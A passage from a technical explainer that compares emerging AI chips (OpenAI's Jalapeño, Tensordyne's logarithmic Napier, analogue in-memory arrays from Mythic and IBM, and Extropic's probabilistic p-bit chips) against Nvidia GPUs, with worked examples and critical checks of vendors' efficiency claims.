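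Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, although OpenAI supplied all the figures. They think Blackwell is the wrong comparison, because Nvidia was already starting to ship its successor, Vera Rubin, which uses the same newer type of memory as Jalapeño. Jalapeño still beat Rubin's early results per megawatt, but the two produced about as many tokens per dollar. Rubin used speculative decoding, in which the system drafts several tokens with little computation and the main model checks them together. Shan and colleagues expect Jalapeño, which was tested without it, to become much cheaper to run when it uses the technique.

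All these tests used single requests with fairly short inputs and did not cover the long conversations of AI agents, which put more strain on memory. OpenAI planned to begin deployment by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most production around the end of 2027. By then Nvidia will have been shipping Rubin for more than a year.

### Tensordyne's 17-fold claim

Tensordyne is trying to sell chips that use a new kind of digital arithmetic on the open market. In June 2026 it announced that it had finished designing its Napier chip and sent it for manufacture (tape-out). According to Converge Digest, the company claims up to 17 times as many tokens per watt as Blackwell systems and 13 times the throughput.

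Napier stores numbers as logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. To multiply 8 by 32, the chip adds their base-2 logarithms, 3 and 5, and gets 8, the logarithm of 256. But addition becomes harder. The logarithm of 8 + 32 is about 5.32, which the chip can't get by simply adding 3 and 5, so it needs extra circuits to approximate it. Neural networks need about as many additions as multiplications, so the benefit depends on how efficiently Tensordyne can approximate these sums.

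More energy-efficient arithmetic is unlikely to provide a 17-fold gain by itself. Eliminating arithmetic's energy use entirely would produce a gain that large only if arithmetic accounted for 94 per cent of a Blackwell system's energy use, and moving data takes much of the energy in inference. Most of the claimed improvement would therefore have to come from Napier's memory, its links between chips or Tensordyne's choice of comparison. Blackwell is also no longer Nvidia's best product. Shan and colleagues put Rubin at 5.4 times the GB200's performance per megawatt, which would reduce a 17-fold lead to about threefold if both figures applied to the same work.

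Tensordyne projected the 17-fold figure before it had working Napier chips to test. Its earlier claim of an eightfold gain rested on simulations, according to HotHardware's *Tensordyne Claims 8x AI Efficiency Boost Over NVIDIA Using Logarithmic Math*. SiliconANGLE's *Tensordyne targets AI inference market with logarithmic math and Juniper-derived rack architecture* (2026) reports that the chip was in production by July 2026. XPU.pub's *Tensordyne Napier* notes that customers will have to adapt their models to logarithmic arithmetic in return for a promised tenfold cost advantage. Graphcore's record is a reason to wait for measurements before believing such claims.

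### Does AI-assisted design change the odds?

OpenAI says that its models helped take the Jalapeño chip from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Shan and colleagues put the time at about 16 months, counting from when OpenAI began hiring the team. Roach (2026) reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that OpenAI halved the usual development time. If so, it saved about nine months. GPUs improving at 40 per cent a year would become about 1.3 times as good in that time. Saving that time helps a chip with a 1.5-fold lead, but it would not have been enough to save Graphcore.

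AI has not shortened the later stages nearly as much. OpenAI taped out Jalapeño in November 2025, waited about six months for working chips, and planned to deploy the first ones about a year after tape-out. Google took 15 months to design its first TPU and deploy it in data centres, without AI tools. The TPU was a much simpler chip on an older manufacturing process, but the comparison shows how much time now goes into manufacturing, testing and building whole systems. A start-up also has to raise money and find customers.

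AI may help Nvidia's rivals more by writing software. Each new chip needs its own kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations, and few people can write fast ones. Within two months, OpenAI had used its coding models to get three open-weight models running well on Jalapeño, though it had not planned for them. On selected parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Shan and colleagues suggest that AI-written kernels could end Nvidia's advantage from CUDA, the software platform that most AI developers use.

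That would remove one of the main reasons customers have stayed with GPUs. But OpenAI had its own experts and unreleased models, and it needed to support only a few programs on one system, whereas a company selling chips to the public has to support whatever its customers run. Nvidia can also use AI to design chips and speed up its software, so cheaper engineering may bring more competitors without giving any of them a lasting lead. Companies that can fill a data centre with their own chips, like Google and OpenAI, are best placed to benefit.

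## Why has analogue computing not displaced digital chips?

Tensordyne's chip is digital. Analogue chips, which compute with voltages and currents, differ from GPUs much more than it does. An analogue memory array can multiply a whole matrix of weights by a list of inputs in one step, without moving the weights. Engineers have built such arrays for neural networks since the 1980s, and at least one was hundreds of times as fast as the workstations of its day, but digital chips still do almost all AI computing.

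### Multiplying with Ohm's law

The standard design, which *ROMER* (2026) sets out for language models, stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell. Conductance, the inverse of resistance, measures how easily current flows. The cells form a grid, and each row carries a voltage that represents one input. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals the voltage times the conductance, so each cell performs one multiplication. All the cells in a column feed the same wire, where their currents add up.

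Take the weights and inputs from the earlier TPU example. The cells in the top row have conductances of 2 and 4 microsiemens, and those in the bottom row 1 and 6. The inputs 3 and 5 become 0.3 and 0.5 volts. The currents, in microamps, are:

- first column: 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1
- second column: 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.2

These correspond to the TPU's answers, 11 and 42. The TPU's grid needed three clock cycles, while the analogue array produces both sums at once. An array with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns would do a million multiplications in a single step. Conductance can't be negative, so designers usually give each weight two cells and subtract one current from the other.

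### Why extra precision costs so much

The random motion of electrons adds noise to every analogue signal, and each extra bit of precision requires halving that noise. Murmann (2021), in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, explains that the noise voltage on a capacitor falls only with the square root of its capacitance. Halving the noise therefore takes four times the capacitance and four times the energy. Going from 4 bits to 8 increases the energy of a digital multiplication only about 4 times, but it increases that of an analogue one 256 times once noise is the limit.

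Sarpeshkar concluded in *Analog Versus Digital* (1998) that the most efficient computer would combine analogue and digital circuits, and restated the reason in *Analog synthetic biology* (2014). An analogue circuit puts all the bits of a number on one wire, which must then have very little noise. A digital circuit spreads them over many wires, each of which only has to distinguish 0 from 1. Digital circuits are therefore always more efficient at high enough precision. Analogue circuits can be more efficient at low precision, because a few cells do the work of the 300 or so transistors in a 4-bit digital multiplier. The precision at which digital becomes more efficient depends on the task and the technology, and Murmann thinks analogue chips will struggle to compete above 6 or 7 bits.

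Neural networks suit analogue arithmetic because a trained network tolerates small errors, especially if developers add noise during training. Training itself needs more precision (Murmann puts the minimum at about 8 bits), so most analogue projects aim only at inference.

### Converters, variation and drift

The rest of the system is digital, so an analogue array needs converters to turn inputs into voltages and column currents back into numbers. Murmann estimates the cost for an array that computes with capacitors:

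energy per multiply-add = converter energy ÷ number of rows + capacitor energy + logic energy

The converter reads each column only once, after all the products have been added, so its energy is divided by the number of rows. It still has to be precise, because a sum of many random products usually varies over a small part of its possible range. Murmann's converter therefore needs about 5 bits more than the inputs do. For 4-bit numbers and 1,152 rows, his formula gives about 1.0 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) for the converter, 0.8 for the capacitors and 1.9 for the logic, or 3.8 in total. For 8-bit numbers, the converter's energy rises to 67 femtojoules. Above 8 bits the total exceeds 200 femtojoules, which digital chips could already match.

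These converters also take up space. Each of Mythic's first-generation analogue chips has nearly 20,000 of them, according to *Mythic raises $125M to break through AI’s power wall*, a post by DCVC, one of the company's investors.

Memory cells cause a different kind of error, because no two are exactly alike and their conductance can change with temperature and age. If the cell with a conductance of 6 in the example drifted to 5.4, the second answer would fall from 42 to 39. Unlike a digital circuit, an analogue array has no standard value to restore the signal to. Rescaling the output can correct drift that affects all cells equally, but uneven drift is harder to fix.

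Cells also wear out with repeated writes. According to Microchip's *Mythic selects memBrain technology from Silicon Storage Technology*, the cell Mythic chose for its next chips will hold up to 8 bits for ten years and survive 100,000 writes. That is plenty for a model that seldom changes, but a training run that updated every weight once a second would reach the limit in 28 hours.

Some analogue chips avoid part of the conversion overhead by working on signals that start out analogue. Aspinity's AML100 monitors a sensor's signal and wakes a digital processor only when it detects something relevant. But designers have still had to overcome the variation that caused problems in earlier analogue AI chips, as Moyer reports in *Aspinity Tackles Analog Variability*.

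### Bell Labs and Intel around 1990

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, joined a group at Bell Laboratories in 1988 that spent a decade building chips for them. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) recalls that the group's first array, made in 1986, had 144 resistors in a square 6 micrometres wide. Its weights were fixed, and the group soon realised that the surrounding amplifiers and converters would cancel the benefit of such small resistors.

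The group's later chip, ANNA (Analog Neural-Network Accelerator), had programmable weights, stored as charge on capacitors. It used 6-bit weights and 3-bit inputs, and added their products as analogue signals. ANNA ran a network for reading handwritten postcodes about 500 times as fast as the best workstations, with comparable accuracy.

The network had 130,000 connections and took about a millisecond to run, so ANNA performed about 130 million multiply-adds per second. That was about 3 per cent of its theoretical peak of 4 billion. LeCun concluded that the performance of the whole system matters much more than raw speed.

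ANNA and a related chip, Net32k, came close to commercial use in reading envelopes and bank cheques, but their developers dropped them in favour of software on digital signal processors. LeCun says that only two years after ANNA, FPGAs, which are rewirable digital chips, could run the same kind of network just as fast. An ordinary processor improving by 48 per cent a year would have needed about 16 years to close a 500-fold gap. ANNA's lead over workstations therefore probably came mostly from specialisation, which digital designers could copy, and much less from analogue arithmetic. A timeline by mfgrobots lists a digital version of ANNA, called DIANA, in 1996.

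Intel announced its own analogue chip, ETANN (Electrically Trainable Analog Neural Network), in 1989. It stored 10,240 weights as electric charge in memory cells that kept their contents without power, so, unlike ANNA, it did not need constant refreshing. ETANN never found a mass market either. LeCun writes that none of the dedicated neural-network hardware built before GPUs succeeded, partly because it was inflexible. Interest in neural networks also faded in the mid-1990s, which would have hurt sales of even a very good chip.

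### Mythic's near-failure and return

Mythic, an American start-up founded in 2012, revived the idea using flash memory, the kind that stores data in phones. It unveiled its M1108 chip in November 2020, but AIwire (2021) noted six months later that the company had yet to report any revenue from sales. *Mythic strapped for cash* (Manners, 2022) reported that by November 2022 it had raised $165.2 million and apparently run out of cash. Its head of engineering, Ty Garibay, wrote that it "ran out of runway with the investors before we could get to revenue".

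Mythic stayed in business and raised another $13 million in March 2023, as EIS reported in *Mythic revived* (2023), and $125 million in December 2025. Mythic (2025) claims that its chips are 100 times as energy-efficient as standard GPUs. Honda and Mythic plan to put a jointly designed chip into cars by the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to Business Wire's *Honda and Mythic Announce Joint Development of 100x Energy-Efficient Analog AI Chip*.

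The hundredfold claim is hard to reconcile with published estimates. Nvidia's GB200 can do about 8 trillion 4-bit operations per joule at its rated power of 1,200 watts, not counting the gain from sparsity. A chip a hundred times as efficient would do about 800 trillion. Murmann's estimate of 3.8 femtojoules works out at 526 trillion, and it covers only the array. Newer manufacturing could improve on his estimate, which assumed a 28-nanometre process. Mythic could also get a larger ratio by comparing its chip with a GPU that serves one user and spends most of its time waiting for memory.

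In June 2026 Mythic announced that it had bought Videantis, a German designer of digital processors (Taylor Wessing, 2026). *Mythic and Videantis* (Harold, 2026) describes the result as a combination of analogue and digital computing, much like the mixture that Sarpeshkar recommended.

### Energy and accuracy in recent chips

IBM has tried several kinds of memory. Its chips from 2023 use phase-change memory, in which heat switches a material between a crystalline state that conducts well and a glassy one that conducts poorly. States in between can represent other weights. For its latest prototype, IBM and the memory maker Micron bonded a logic chip to flash memory with many layers of cells. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compares that prototype with other recent chips. All the chips in the table take 8-bit inputs.

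| Chip | Memory | Process (nanometres) | Trillion operations per joule | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic's founders, 2022 | Analogue flash | 40 | 5.2 | Not given |
| IBM speech chip, 2023 | Analogue phase-change | 14 | 20 | 0.9 on speech |
| IBM 64-core chip, 2023 | Analogue phase-change | 14 | 9.8 | 0.9 on simple images |
| Resistive-memory chip, 2025 | Analogue resistive | 65 | 20.7 | 1.6 on handwritten digits |
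| IBM and Micron, 2026 | Analogue flash | 14 | 4.2 | 0.4 and 3.2 on images |
| Digital in-memory chip, 2026 | Digital SRAM | 16 | 62.8 | Not given |

The accuracy figures come from complete networks, but the energy figures cover only the arrays and the circuits around them. For the IBM and Micron prototype, Narayanan and colleagues measured power while the chip repeated a few matrix multiplications, and they ran the other steps of the network in software. A complete system would use more energy. Murmann cites an earlier chip whose efficiency fell by a factor of about 4.5 when its designers included the energy used to read and write external buffers.

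On CIFAR-10, a test with ten types of image, the IBM and Micron chip scored 95.96 per cent, compared with 96.39 per cent in software. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred types, it scored 76.57 per cent, compared with 79.8 per cent in software. The network had only 11 million weights, so these results are weak evidence about large language models.

The digital chip in the table is the best match for this prototype because it dates from the same year and uses a similar manufacturing process. The digital chip did 15 times as many operations per joule and used 8-bit weights, while the analogue chip's errors were equivalent to using 3- to 4-bit weights. But the digital chip holds only about 130,000 weights, compared with 25 million on the analogue one, and its energy figure leaves out the energy used to load new weights.

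Mythic's 2022 analogue chip did 5.2 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. Nvidia's H100, from the same year, does about 2.8 trillion. The analogue chip was less than twice as efficient, though it used a much older manufacturing process.

Makers of newer commercial chips promise more. *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026) reports that EnCharge AI is aiming for 200 trillion operations per second at 8.25 watts on a card that fits inside a laptop. That equals 24 trillion operations per joule, three times the GB200's 4-bit figure and six times its 8-bit figure. EnCharge computes with capacitors, which manufacturers can make more uniform than resistive memory cells. The start-up TetraMem is aiming for 50 to 80 trillion operations per joule with its MLX300, which uses 4-bit weights (Peddie, 2026, *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*). Nvidia's small digital research chip has already beaten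 that target at 4 bits, although only under favourable conditions.

### What 4-bit digital chips change

Nvidia's move to 4-bit numbers has weakened the long-standing objection that analogue AI chips are too imprecise, because developers now run large models at a precision that analogue arrays can nearly reach. But a digital multiplication at 4 bits also takes only about a quarter of the resources it needs at 8 bits, so analogue chips now face a much more efficient rival at the low precision where they should do best.

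The new digital formats are also hard for analogue arrays to handle. Many are floating-point, meaning that some bits (the exponent) set each number's scale. Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization*, explain that an ordinary array has to put all its numbers on one common scale before it can add them. Three exponent bits, for example, can multiply a number by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. Putting every number on the same scale then takes seven extra bits, and each one can quadruple the converter's energy. Designers usually drop the lowest bits instead and accept some error.

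Nvidia gives each group of about 16 numbers its own scale factor, which causes a similar problem. An array that has to stop after 16 products to apply a new scale can't spread the energy of one conversion over a thousand rows. By Murmann's formula, the converter would then use 38 femtojoules per multiply-add, ten times the total for his large 4-bit array. Developers could use one scale for a whole column, but rounding errors would be larger.

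Rojkov and colleagues propose a circuit that applies each number's scale inside the array. In their model, it handles an input range 4 bits wider for the same energy and lets the converter use at least 1.5 fewer bits. Where thermal noise sets the limit, saving 1.5 bits cuts the converter's energy eightfold. They have not yet measured the circuit on a chip.

### Does avoiding data movement make up for this?

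Supporters of analogue chips reply that the comparison should focus on moving data, which takes far more energy than arithmetic. On Dally's figures, reading an 8-bit weight from a separate memory chip takes about 160 picojoules. An analogue array never has to read its weights out. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the case for computing inside memory gets stronger as models grow beyond today's roughly 10¹² weights.

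How much this saves depends on how often a digital chip uses each weight it reads. The 2026 digital chip in the table takes 32 femtojoules per multiply-add, 444 fewer than the 476 of the analogue IBM and Micron chip. Reading a weight takes the digital chip another 160 picojoules, so the analogue chip is more efficient only if the digital chip uses each weight fewer than about 360 times before replacing it. For IBM's more efficient speech chip, the threshold is about 2,300 uses. Modern memory stacked beside the processor takes less energy to read, which lowers both thresholds.

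A data centre that runs a language model for hundreds of users at once can reuse each weight hundreds of times. A car or a camera usually runs a model for one user, so analogue chips have a better chance there. Mythic's agreement with Honda is consistent with this.

Digital chips can also avoid reading weights from separate memory. Groq keeps all of a model's weights on its chips, and the digital chip in the table computes inside its memory array. Much of the benefit that supporters describe therefore comes from where the weights are stored rather than from analogue arithmetic. Murmann similarly argues that, for networks with 1-bit weights, digital designs with the same layout come close to analogue ones.

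Density is a more distinctive advantage. The IBM and Micron prototype fits about 5 million weights into a square millimetre, so a model with 70 billion weights would need about 17 800-square-millimetre chips. Groq needs more than 300 chips for a model of that size, although it stores 8 bits per weight. IBM's phase-change speech chip was much less dense, and the same model would have needed about 1,300 large chips. If Micron's flash works as well in a full product, analogue chips could hold large models that would be too expensive to store in digital on-chip memory.

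Even then, some data has to move or change. A language model's key-value cache grows with every token, and *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that running a model increasingly involves steps other than simple matrix multiplication. *ROMER* describes how an array could also hold the cache. But if each cell were rewritten every minute for a new conversation, a memory rated for 100,000 writes would last about 69 days. IBM and Micron instead propose keeping the weights in flash and the cache in ordinary memory, which limits the saving to part of the work.

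Murmann thought an analogue chip might show a 5- to 10-fold advantage in realistic use, but only if its designers dealt with data movement and flexibility from the start. GPUs improving at 40 per cent a year take five to seven years to gain that much. None of the measured chips in the table has shown such a lead over a digital chip of the same year and precision.

*Physical Foundation Models* suggests going further and building the weights permanently into an analogue system, which would remove the circuits needed to reprogram them. Owners could update a small fraction of the weights, but would have to replace the hardware to switch to a much better model. If better algorithms and data keep making models about three times as cheap to run each year, a fixed chip with a tenfold energy advantage would lose it in about two years, even if digital chips did not improve.

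## What have probabilistic and thermodynamic chips shown?

Electrical noise limits the precision of analogue chips, but some engineers want to use it as an efficient source of the random numbers that many AI programs need. They call chips that do this probabilistic or thermodynamic. The American start-up Extropic has made the best-known claim for them, a 10,000-fold energy saving over a GPU, based on a simulation. Its later estimate of the saving for a small language model is much lower.

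### How a network of p-bits works

A p-bit, or probabilistic bit, is a circuit that outputs 0 or 1 at random, with a probability set by its input. With no input, each value is equally likely. Singh, Mohseni-Rajaee and colleagues (2026), in *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion*, give a rule equivalent to this one:

probability of a 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2βI))

I = bias + sum of (connection strength × neighbour's value)

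In the second line, a neighbour at 1 counts as +1 and a neighbour at 0 counts as −1. The constant β sets how closely the p-bit follows its input, from a purely random output when β is zero to an almost certain one when β is very large.

Suppose three p-bits, A, B and C, stand in a row. B has a connection of strength 0.5 to each of the others, there are no biases, and β is 1. Then:

- A and C each become 1 with a probability of 73 per cent if B is 1, and 27 per cent if B is 0
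- B becomes 1 with a probability of 88 per cent if A and C are both 1, 50 per cent if they differ, and 12 per cent if both are 0

You can follow the process by hand, starting with the pattern 010. For each update, you draw a random number between 0 and 1, then set the p-bit to 1 if the number is below its probability of being 1, and to 0 otherwise.

1. A and C have no direct connection, so they can update together. B is 1, so each has a 73 per cent chance. The draws are 0.40 and 0.65, and both become 1.
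2. B now has an 88 per cent chance. The draw is 0.20, so it stays at 1, and the pattern is 111.
3. A and C update again. The draws are 0.91 and 0.30, so A becomes 0 and C stays at 1.
4. B's neighbours now differ, so its chance is 50 per cent. The draw is 0.62, and the pattern becomes 001.

This procedure is called Gibbs sampling. After many rounds, the network spends 26.7 per cent of its time in each of the patterns 000 and 111, 9.8 per cent in each of the four patterns where one end differs from the other two p-bits, and 3.6 per cent in each of 010 and 101. Physicists assign each pattern an "energy", a score that is lower for more likely patterns and is unrelated to the joules the chip uses. A programmer can choose the connections so that the likely patterns correspond to realistic images or, as in the related Ising machines, to good solutions of a scheduling problem.

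### What randomness costs a GPU

A GPU can follow the same rule, but only with arithmetic. For each update it fetches the connection strengths and the neighbours' values, computes their weighted sum, works out the probability and generates a pseudorandom number to compare with it. Its circuits are deterministic, so it makes that number by multiplying and scrambling the bits of a counter. A p-bit chip stores the connection strengths beside each p-bit and generates the random bit there.

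Singh and colleagues compared the energy that a GPU (an Nvidia A100), an FPGA and magnetic devices need to produce 32-bit random numbers. They measured the GPU and the FPGA, but the figures for the magnetic devices are projections.

| Hardware | Trillion numbers per second | Power (watts) | Picojoules per number | Gain over GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 1 | 280 | 280 | 1× |
| FPGA | 15 | 25 | 1.7 | 170× |
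| Magnetic devices | 31 | 2 | 0.06 | 4,400× |

The FPGA in this comparison generates its random numbers with shift registers, simple digital circuits that move a row of bits along and combine some of them, rather than with physical noise. The 170-fold gain therefore comes from specialised digital hardware. If the projection is right, physical randomness would multiply that gain by about 26. The shift registers produce lower-quality random numbers than a GPU's usual generator, but they are good enough for many sampling tasks.

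The magnetic device in the last row has two magnetic layers separated by a thin barrier. One layer is so unstable that heat alone flips it within nanoseconds. *CMOS-integrated superparamagnetic tunnel junction-based p-bit* (2026) describes combining these devices with ordinary transistors as difficult but necessary for the technology to scale, and reports a circuit that combines them.

Generating random numbers faster doesn't speed up a whole task by the same amount. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (Aadit, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine built from 18 FPGAs that makes a trillion updates a second to its p-bits, or probabilistic bits. The researchers used a smaller version with six FPGAs to test what happens when p-bits update faster than the chips can exchange results. The task was to find low-energy patterns in a network of 50,653 p-bits with conflicting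 connections. Raising the update rate about 500-fold let the machine reach an easy target 411 times as fast, but a harder one only 62 times as fast, because many p-bits were responding to outdated values from other chips.

### Three earlier attempts

Krishna Palem, a computer scientist at Rice University, developed probabilistic CMOS in the 2000s. Lowering a transistor's voltage saves energy but lets noise change some results. Palem proposed doing this where errors would cause little harm or where a program needed random numbers anyway. In 2009 his group reported that a test chip for encryption used one-thirtieth as much energy as conventional technology and ran seven times as fast. Encryption needs random numbers, so it suited the chip unusually well. Palem's group later turned to circuits that save energy by giving predictable but inexact answers. Probabilistic CMOS never became a mass-market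 technology.

Lyric Semiconductor, a spin-off from MIT, designed circuits whose signals represented probabilities instead of 0s and 1s. In 2010 it announced an error-correction circuit for flash memory, which it said was 30 times smaller than a digital equivalent and used a twelfth of the power. It also planned a programmable processor that would be up to 1,000 times as efficient at calculations with probabilities. The chip maker Analog Devices bought Lyric in 2011, and the programmable processor did not reach a wide market.

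Joseph Bates, the founder of Singular Computing, wanted to fill a chip with very small arithmetic units whose answers could be wrong by about 1 per cent. The errors came from approximate arithmetic, not noise. In 2011 he expected these chips to be thousands of times as efficient as ordinary processors at tasks such as processing video. Singular built prototypes but never sold chips on a large scale. In 2019 it sued Google, alleging that the TPU infringed its patents. Google denied this, and they settled in January 2024 without disclosing the terms.

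Whatever the merits of that lawsuit, low-precision arithmetic did spread, but through TPUs and GPUs rather than Singular's chips.

### Extropic's 10,000-fold estimate

Extropic makes p-bits from ordinary transistors, which avoids the difficulty of adding magnetic devices to a chip. It runs the transistors at voltages too low to turn them fully on. The current is then so small that the random movement of individual electrons changes the output, and a control voltage sets the probability that the output is 1. Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) tested such a circuit in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* and found that it takes about 100 nanoseconds to produce a fresh random bit.

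They also tried to solve a problem that had held back earlier p-bit machines. A network that has learned to draw clothes should make shirts and shoes likely, and meaningless mixtures of the two unlikely. But Gibbs sampling changes a pattern in small steps, so it has to pass through these mixtures to get from a shirt to a shoe. Less likely patterns have higher energy, and the chance of moving to one falls exponentially with the rise in energy. With β at 1, the chance of a 10-unit rise is about 1 in 22,000. Sampling can therefore get stuck for longer as the network learns to make the mixtures less likely.

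Jelinčič and colleagues avoid this by borrowing from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages. They use a chain of up to eight p-bit networks. The first starts from random bits, and each network makes the image a little clearer. Each network only has to sample patterns close to its input, so it rarely has to cross a large gap.

The benchmark was Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, which they reduced to black and white pixels. Their energy estimate is

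energy per image = stages × updates per p-bit × number of p-bits × energy per update

Generating an image takes about 20 nanojoules. Each of 8 stages updates a 70 by 70 grid of p-bits 250 times, at about 2 femtojoules per p-bit update. GPU models that produce images of similar quality are estimated to need about 10,000 times as much energy.

Nobody had built this machine, so the researchers simulated the p-bit networks on GPUs to estimate image quality. They estimated energy use by combining data on their random-number circuit with physical models of the wiring, the clock and the circuits that add up each p-bit's inputs. *npj Unconventional Computing* published the work in 2026. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use* correctly explained that only the random-number circuit existed in hardware. *Thermodynamic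 Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (De, 2026) wrongly reports that Extropic had achieved the gain on a manufactured chip, then calculates a theoretical gain of 10 million for a different design.

Jelinčič and colleagues calculated the GPU baseline by dividing the number of operations by the chip's rated operations per joule, which favours the GPU by assuming that it is always fully busy. But they used the A100's rating for 32-bit numbers, about 0.05 trillion operations per joule. The H100 can do 1.4 trillion on 16-bit numbers, about 29 times as many. Neural networks usually work well at 16 bits, and if the ones in this comparison did too, the advantage over the GPU would fall from 10,000-fold to about 350-fold.

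The researchers calculate that a GPU simulating the same p-bit networks would use roughly as much energy as a GPU running a small conventional image generator of similar quality. Most of the projected saving therefore seems to come from the hardware rather than the choice of algorithm.

### Z1 and a language model

Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) introduced the company's first large chip, Z1. It has 269,568 p-bits, each connected to 16 others, and Extropic says the chip will update them more than 50 million times a second on less than one watt. The company has sent the design for manufacture and plans to offer early access in 2027.

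Extropic's *Z1T* (September 2026) described how Z1 might run a language model similar to a transformer. The method uses the average of many samples from a p-bit. If the p-bit's neighbours stay fixed during sampling, this average approaches tanh(βI), where tanh is an S-shaped function that neural networks have long used as an activation function. One p-bit can therefore both add up its weighted inputs and apply the activation function.

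Z1T represents each input number with four p-bits, worth 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, so a p-bit with 16 connections can receive only four numbers. Each node in an ordinary transformer of the same width receives 512. The weights have 4 bits each.

Averaging also takes time. With 32 samples, the number Extropic assumes for each layer, the typical error of an average can be as large as 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1. Halving the error takes four times as many samples and therefore four times the energy. Analogue circuits also need four times the energy for each extra bit of precision. Extropic's main results on model quality do not include the effect of rounding these intermediate values.

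An FPGA beside the chip does the work that the p-bits can't, including part of the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones. For a four-layer model, Extropic estimates that the p-bits would use 8.74 nanojoules per token and the FPGA 285.78, for a total of about 295 nanojoules. How this compares with the energy use of an H100 GPU depends on how busy the GPU is.

| Share of the H100's peak speed in use | H100 energy per token (microjoules) | Whole Z1T system | Layers on Z1 only |
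|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.9 | 139× | 4,680× |
| 50% | 8.17 | 28× | 935× |
| 100% | 4.09 | 14× | 468× |

Extropic's headline figure of more than 100-fold is based on the first row. All the Z1 figures are projected from measurements of similar p-bits on an earlier test chip.

### Are the baselines fair?

The energy figure for the H100 in this study is generous to the GPU. Extropic assumes 0.177 picojoules per operation and labels this a 32-bit figure, but it matches the chip's peak rate for 8-bit numbers with sparsity. The assumed workload is much less favourable, because the H100 runs Z1T as if every node were connected to every possible input. All but four of at least 512 weights per node are zero, so at least 127 of every 128 multiplications contribute nothing to the result.

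GPUs are poor at skipping scattered zeros, so this is a realistic estimate of what an H100 would need to run Z1T. But someone with an H100 would instead train a smaller model with dense connections, and Extropic's own experiments on GPT-2-style models suggest that dense models make better use of each operation. If a dense model with a 128th as many weights worked equally well, and the H100 stayed equally busy, the 139-fold gain would shrink to 1.1-fold. Very small models tend to leave a GPU partly idle, so the true gain could be higher.

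The table also leaves out the readout, the final step, which scores every possible next token. Counting the readout, which runs on the FPGA, raises Z1T's energy from 0.29 to about 136 microjoules per token. If the H100 used the same amount for readout, the advantage would be only 1.3-fold even at 10 per cent utilisation. Readout is a smaller share of the work in larger models, so omitting it matters less for them. Extropic also excludes the energy for moving data between the FPGA and Z1 and does not work out how many Z1 chips the model would need.

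Its speed comparison has a similar weakness. Extropic expects Z1T to take 59 microseconds per token for a single user, compared with 102 on an H100 with optimised software. At that speed the H100 uses only 0.006 per cent of its peak capacity. Extropic acknowledges that a GPU would be far more efficient if it processed many requests together, as data centres normally do.

The Z1T study also implies a smaller advantage for images. It assumes 13 femtojoules per sample, more than six times the figure in the 2025 paper. With that assumption and a 16-bit H100 as the comparison, the 10,000-fold advantage on Fashion-MNIST would fall to about 50-fold. That would still be a large gain, but the task already takes almost no energy.

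A digital p-bit chip is another possible rival. Aadit and colleagues project that one section of their machine, with about 8,400 p-bits, would use 248 milliwatts as a custom chip running at 100 million cycles per second. If every p-bit updated on each cycle, that would be about 0.3 picojoules per update. Extropic's figure is more than 20 times lower, though its p-bits have more connections and neither chip yet exists in a form anyone can measure. Like the FPGA result, the digital chip's estimate suggests that designers could get much of the gain over GPUs without physical noise.

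### Why the gain shrank

The claimed energy saving fell as Extropic moved towards mainstream AI, because p-bits could do less of the computation. They did nearly all of it in the black and white image test. For the colour photographs in CIFAR-10, Jelinčič and colleagues needed a conventional neural network to translate between the images and patterns of bits. That network was about a tenth the size of a comparable image generator, so they estimated the total energy saving at roughly tenfold.

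In Z1T, the FPGA uses 97 per cent of the energy even without the readout, so if the p-bits used no energy, the total would fall by only 3 per cent. Anton's designers faced the same limit with their force pipelines. Extropic hopes to reach a 1,000-fold advantage by moving more of the FPGA's work onto low-voltage circuits. On its own figures, with the H100 at 10 per cent utilisation, it would have to cut the energy for this work to about a ninth.

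Large models would also need many chips. Z1 has about 2.1 million connections, and Z1T uses four of them for each weight, so one chip can hold at most about 530,000 weights. A model with 70 billion non-zero weights would need more than 130,000 chips to hold them all at once. Extropic's planned cluster of a billion p-bits, which it hopes to build in 2027, would hold about 2 billion weights. Loading new weights during each calculation would reduce the number of chips needed, but it would bring back the data movement the design is meant to avoid.

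Extropic (2026) announced on 29 July that it had signed a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million to develop its chips and manufacture them in the United States. The money could help Extropic reach the point where others can measure its chips, but it is not evidence that they work as well as the company expects.

### Normal Computing

Normal Computing, another American start-up, uses noise in a different way. TechRadar's *Chip designer you've never heard of brings out first thermodynamic silicon* reports that the company has taped out a chip called CN101 for random sampling and linear algebra, which includes solving large sets of equations. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, presents CN101 in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) as part of a programme on computing methods inspired by nature.

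Thermodynamic linear algebra solves equations using noisy circuits that settle around the answer. To solve 4x = 8, engineers would build a circuit in which one force pulls a voltage towards zero with a strength of 4 times its value and another pushes it up with a constant strength of 8. The two forces balance at 2. Noise keeps the voltage moving, but its average is the answer. Connecting many such circuits solves many equations together, and the way their voltages vary together gives the inverse of the equations' matrix of coefficients, which takes a lot of computation to find digitally. As with p-bits, a more precise average takes longer.

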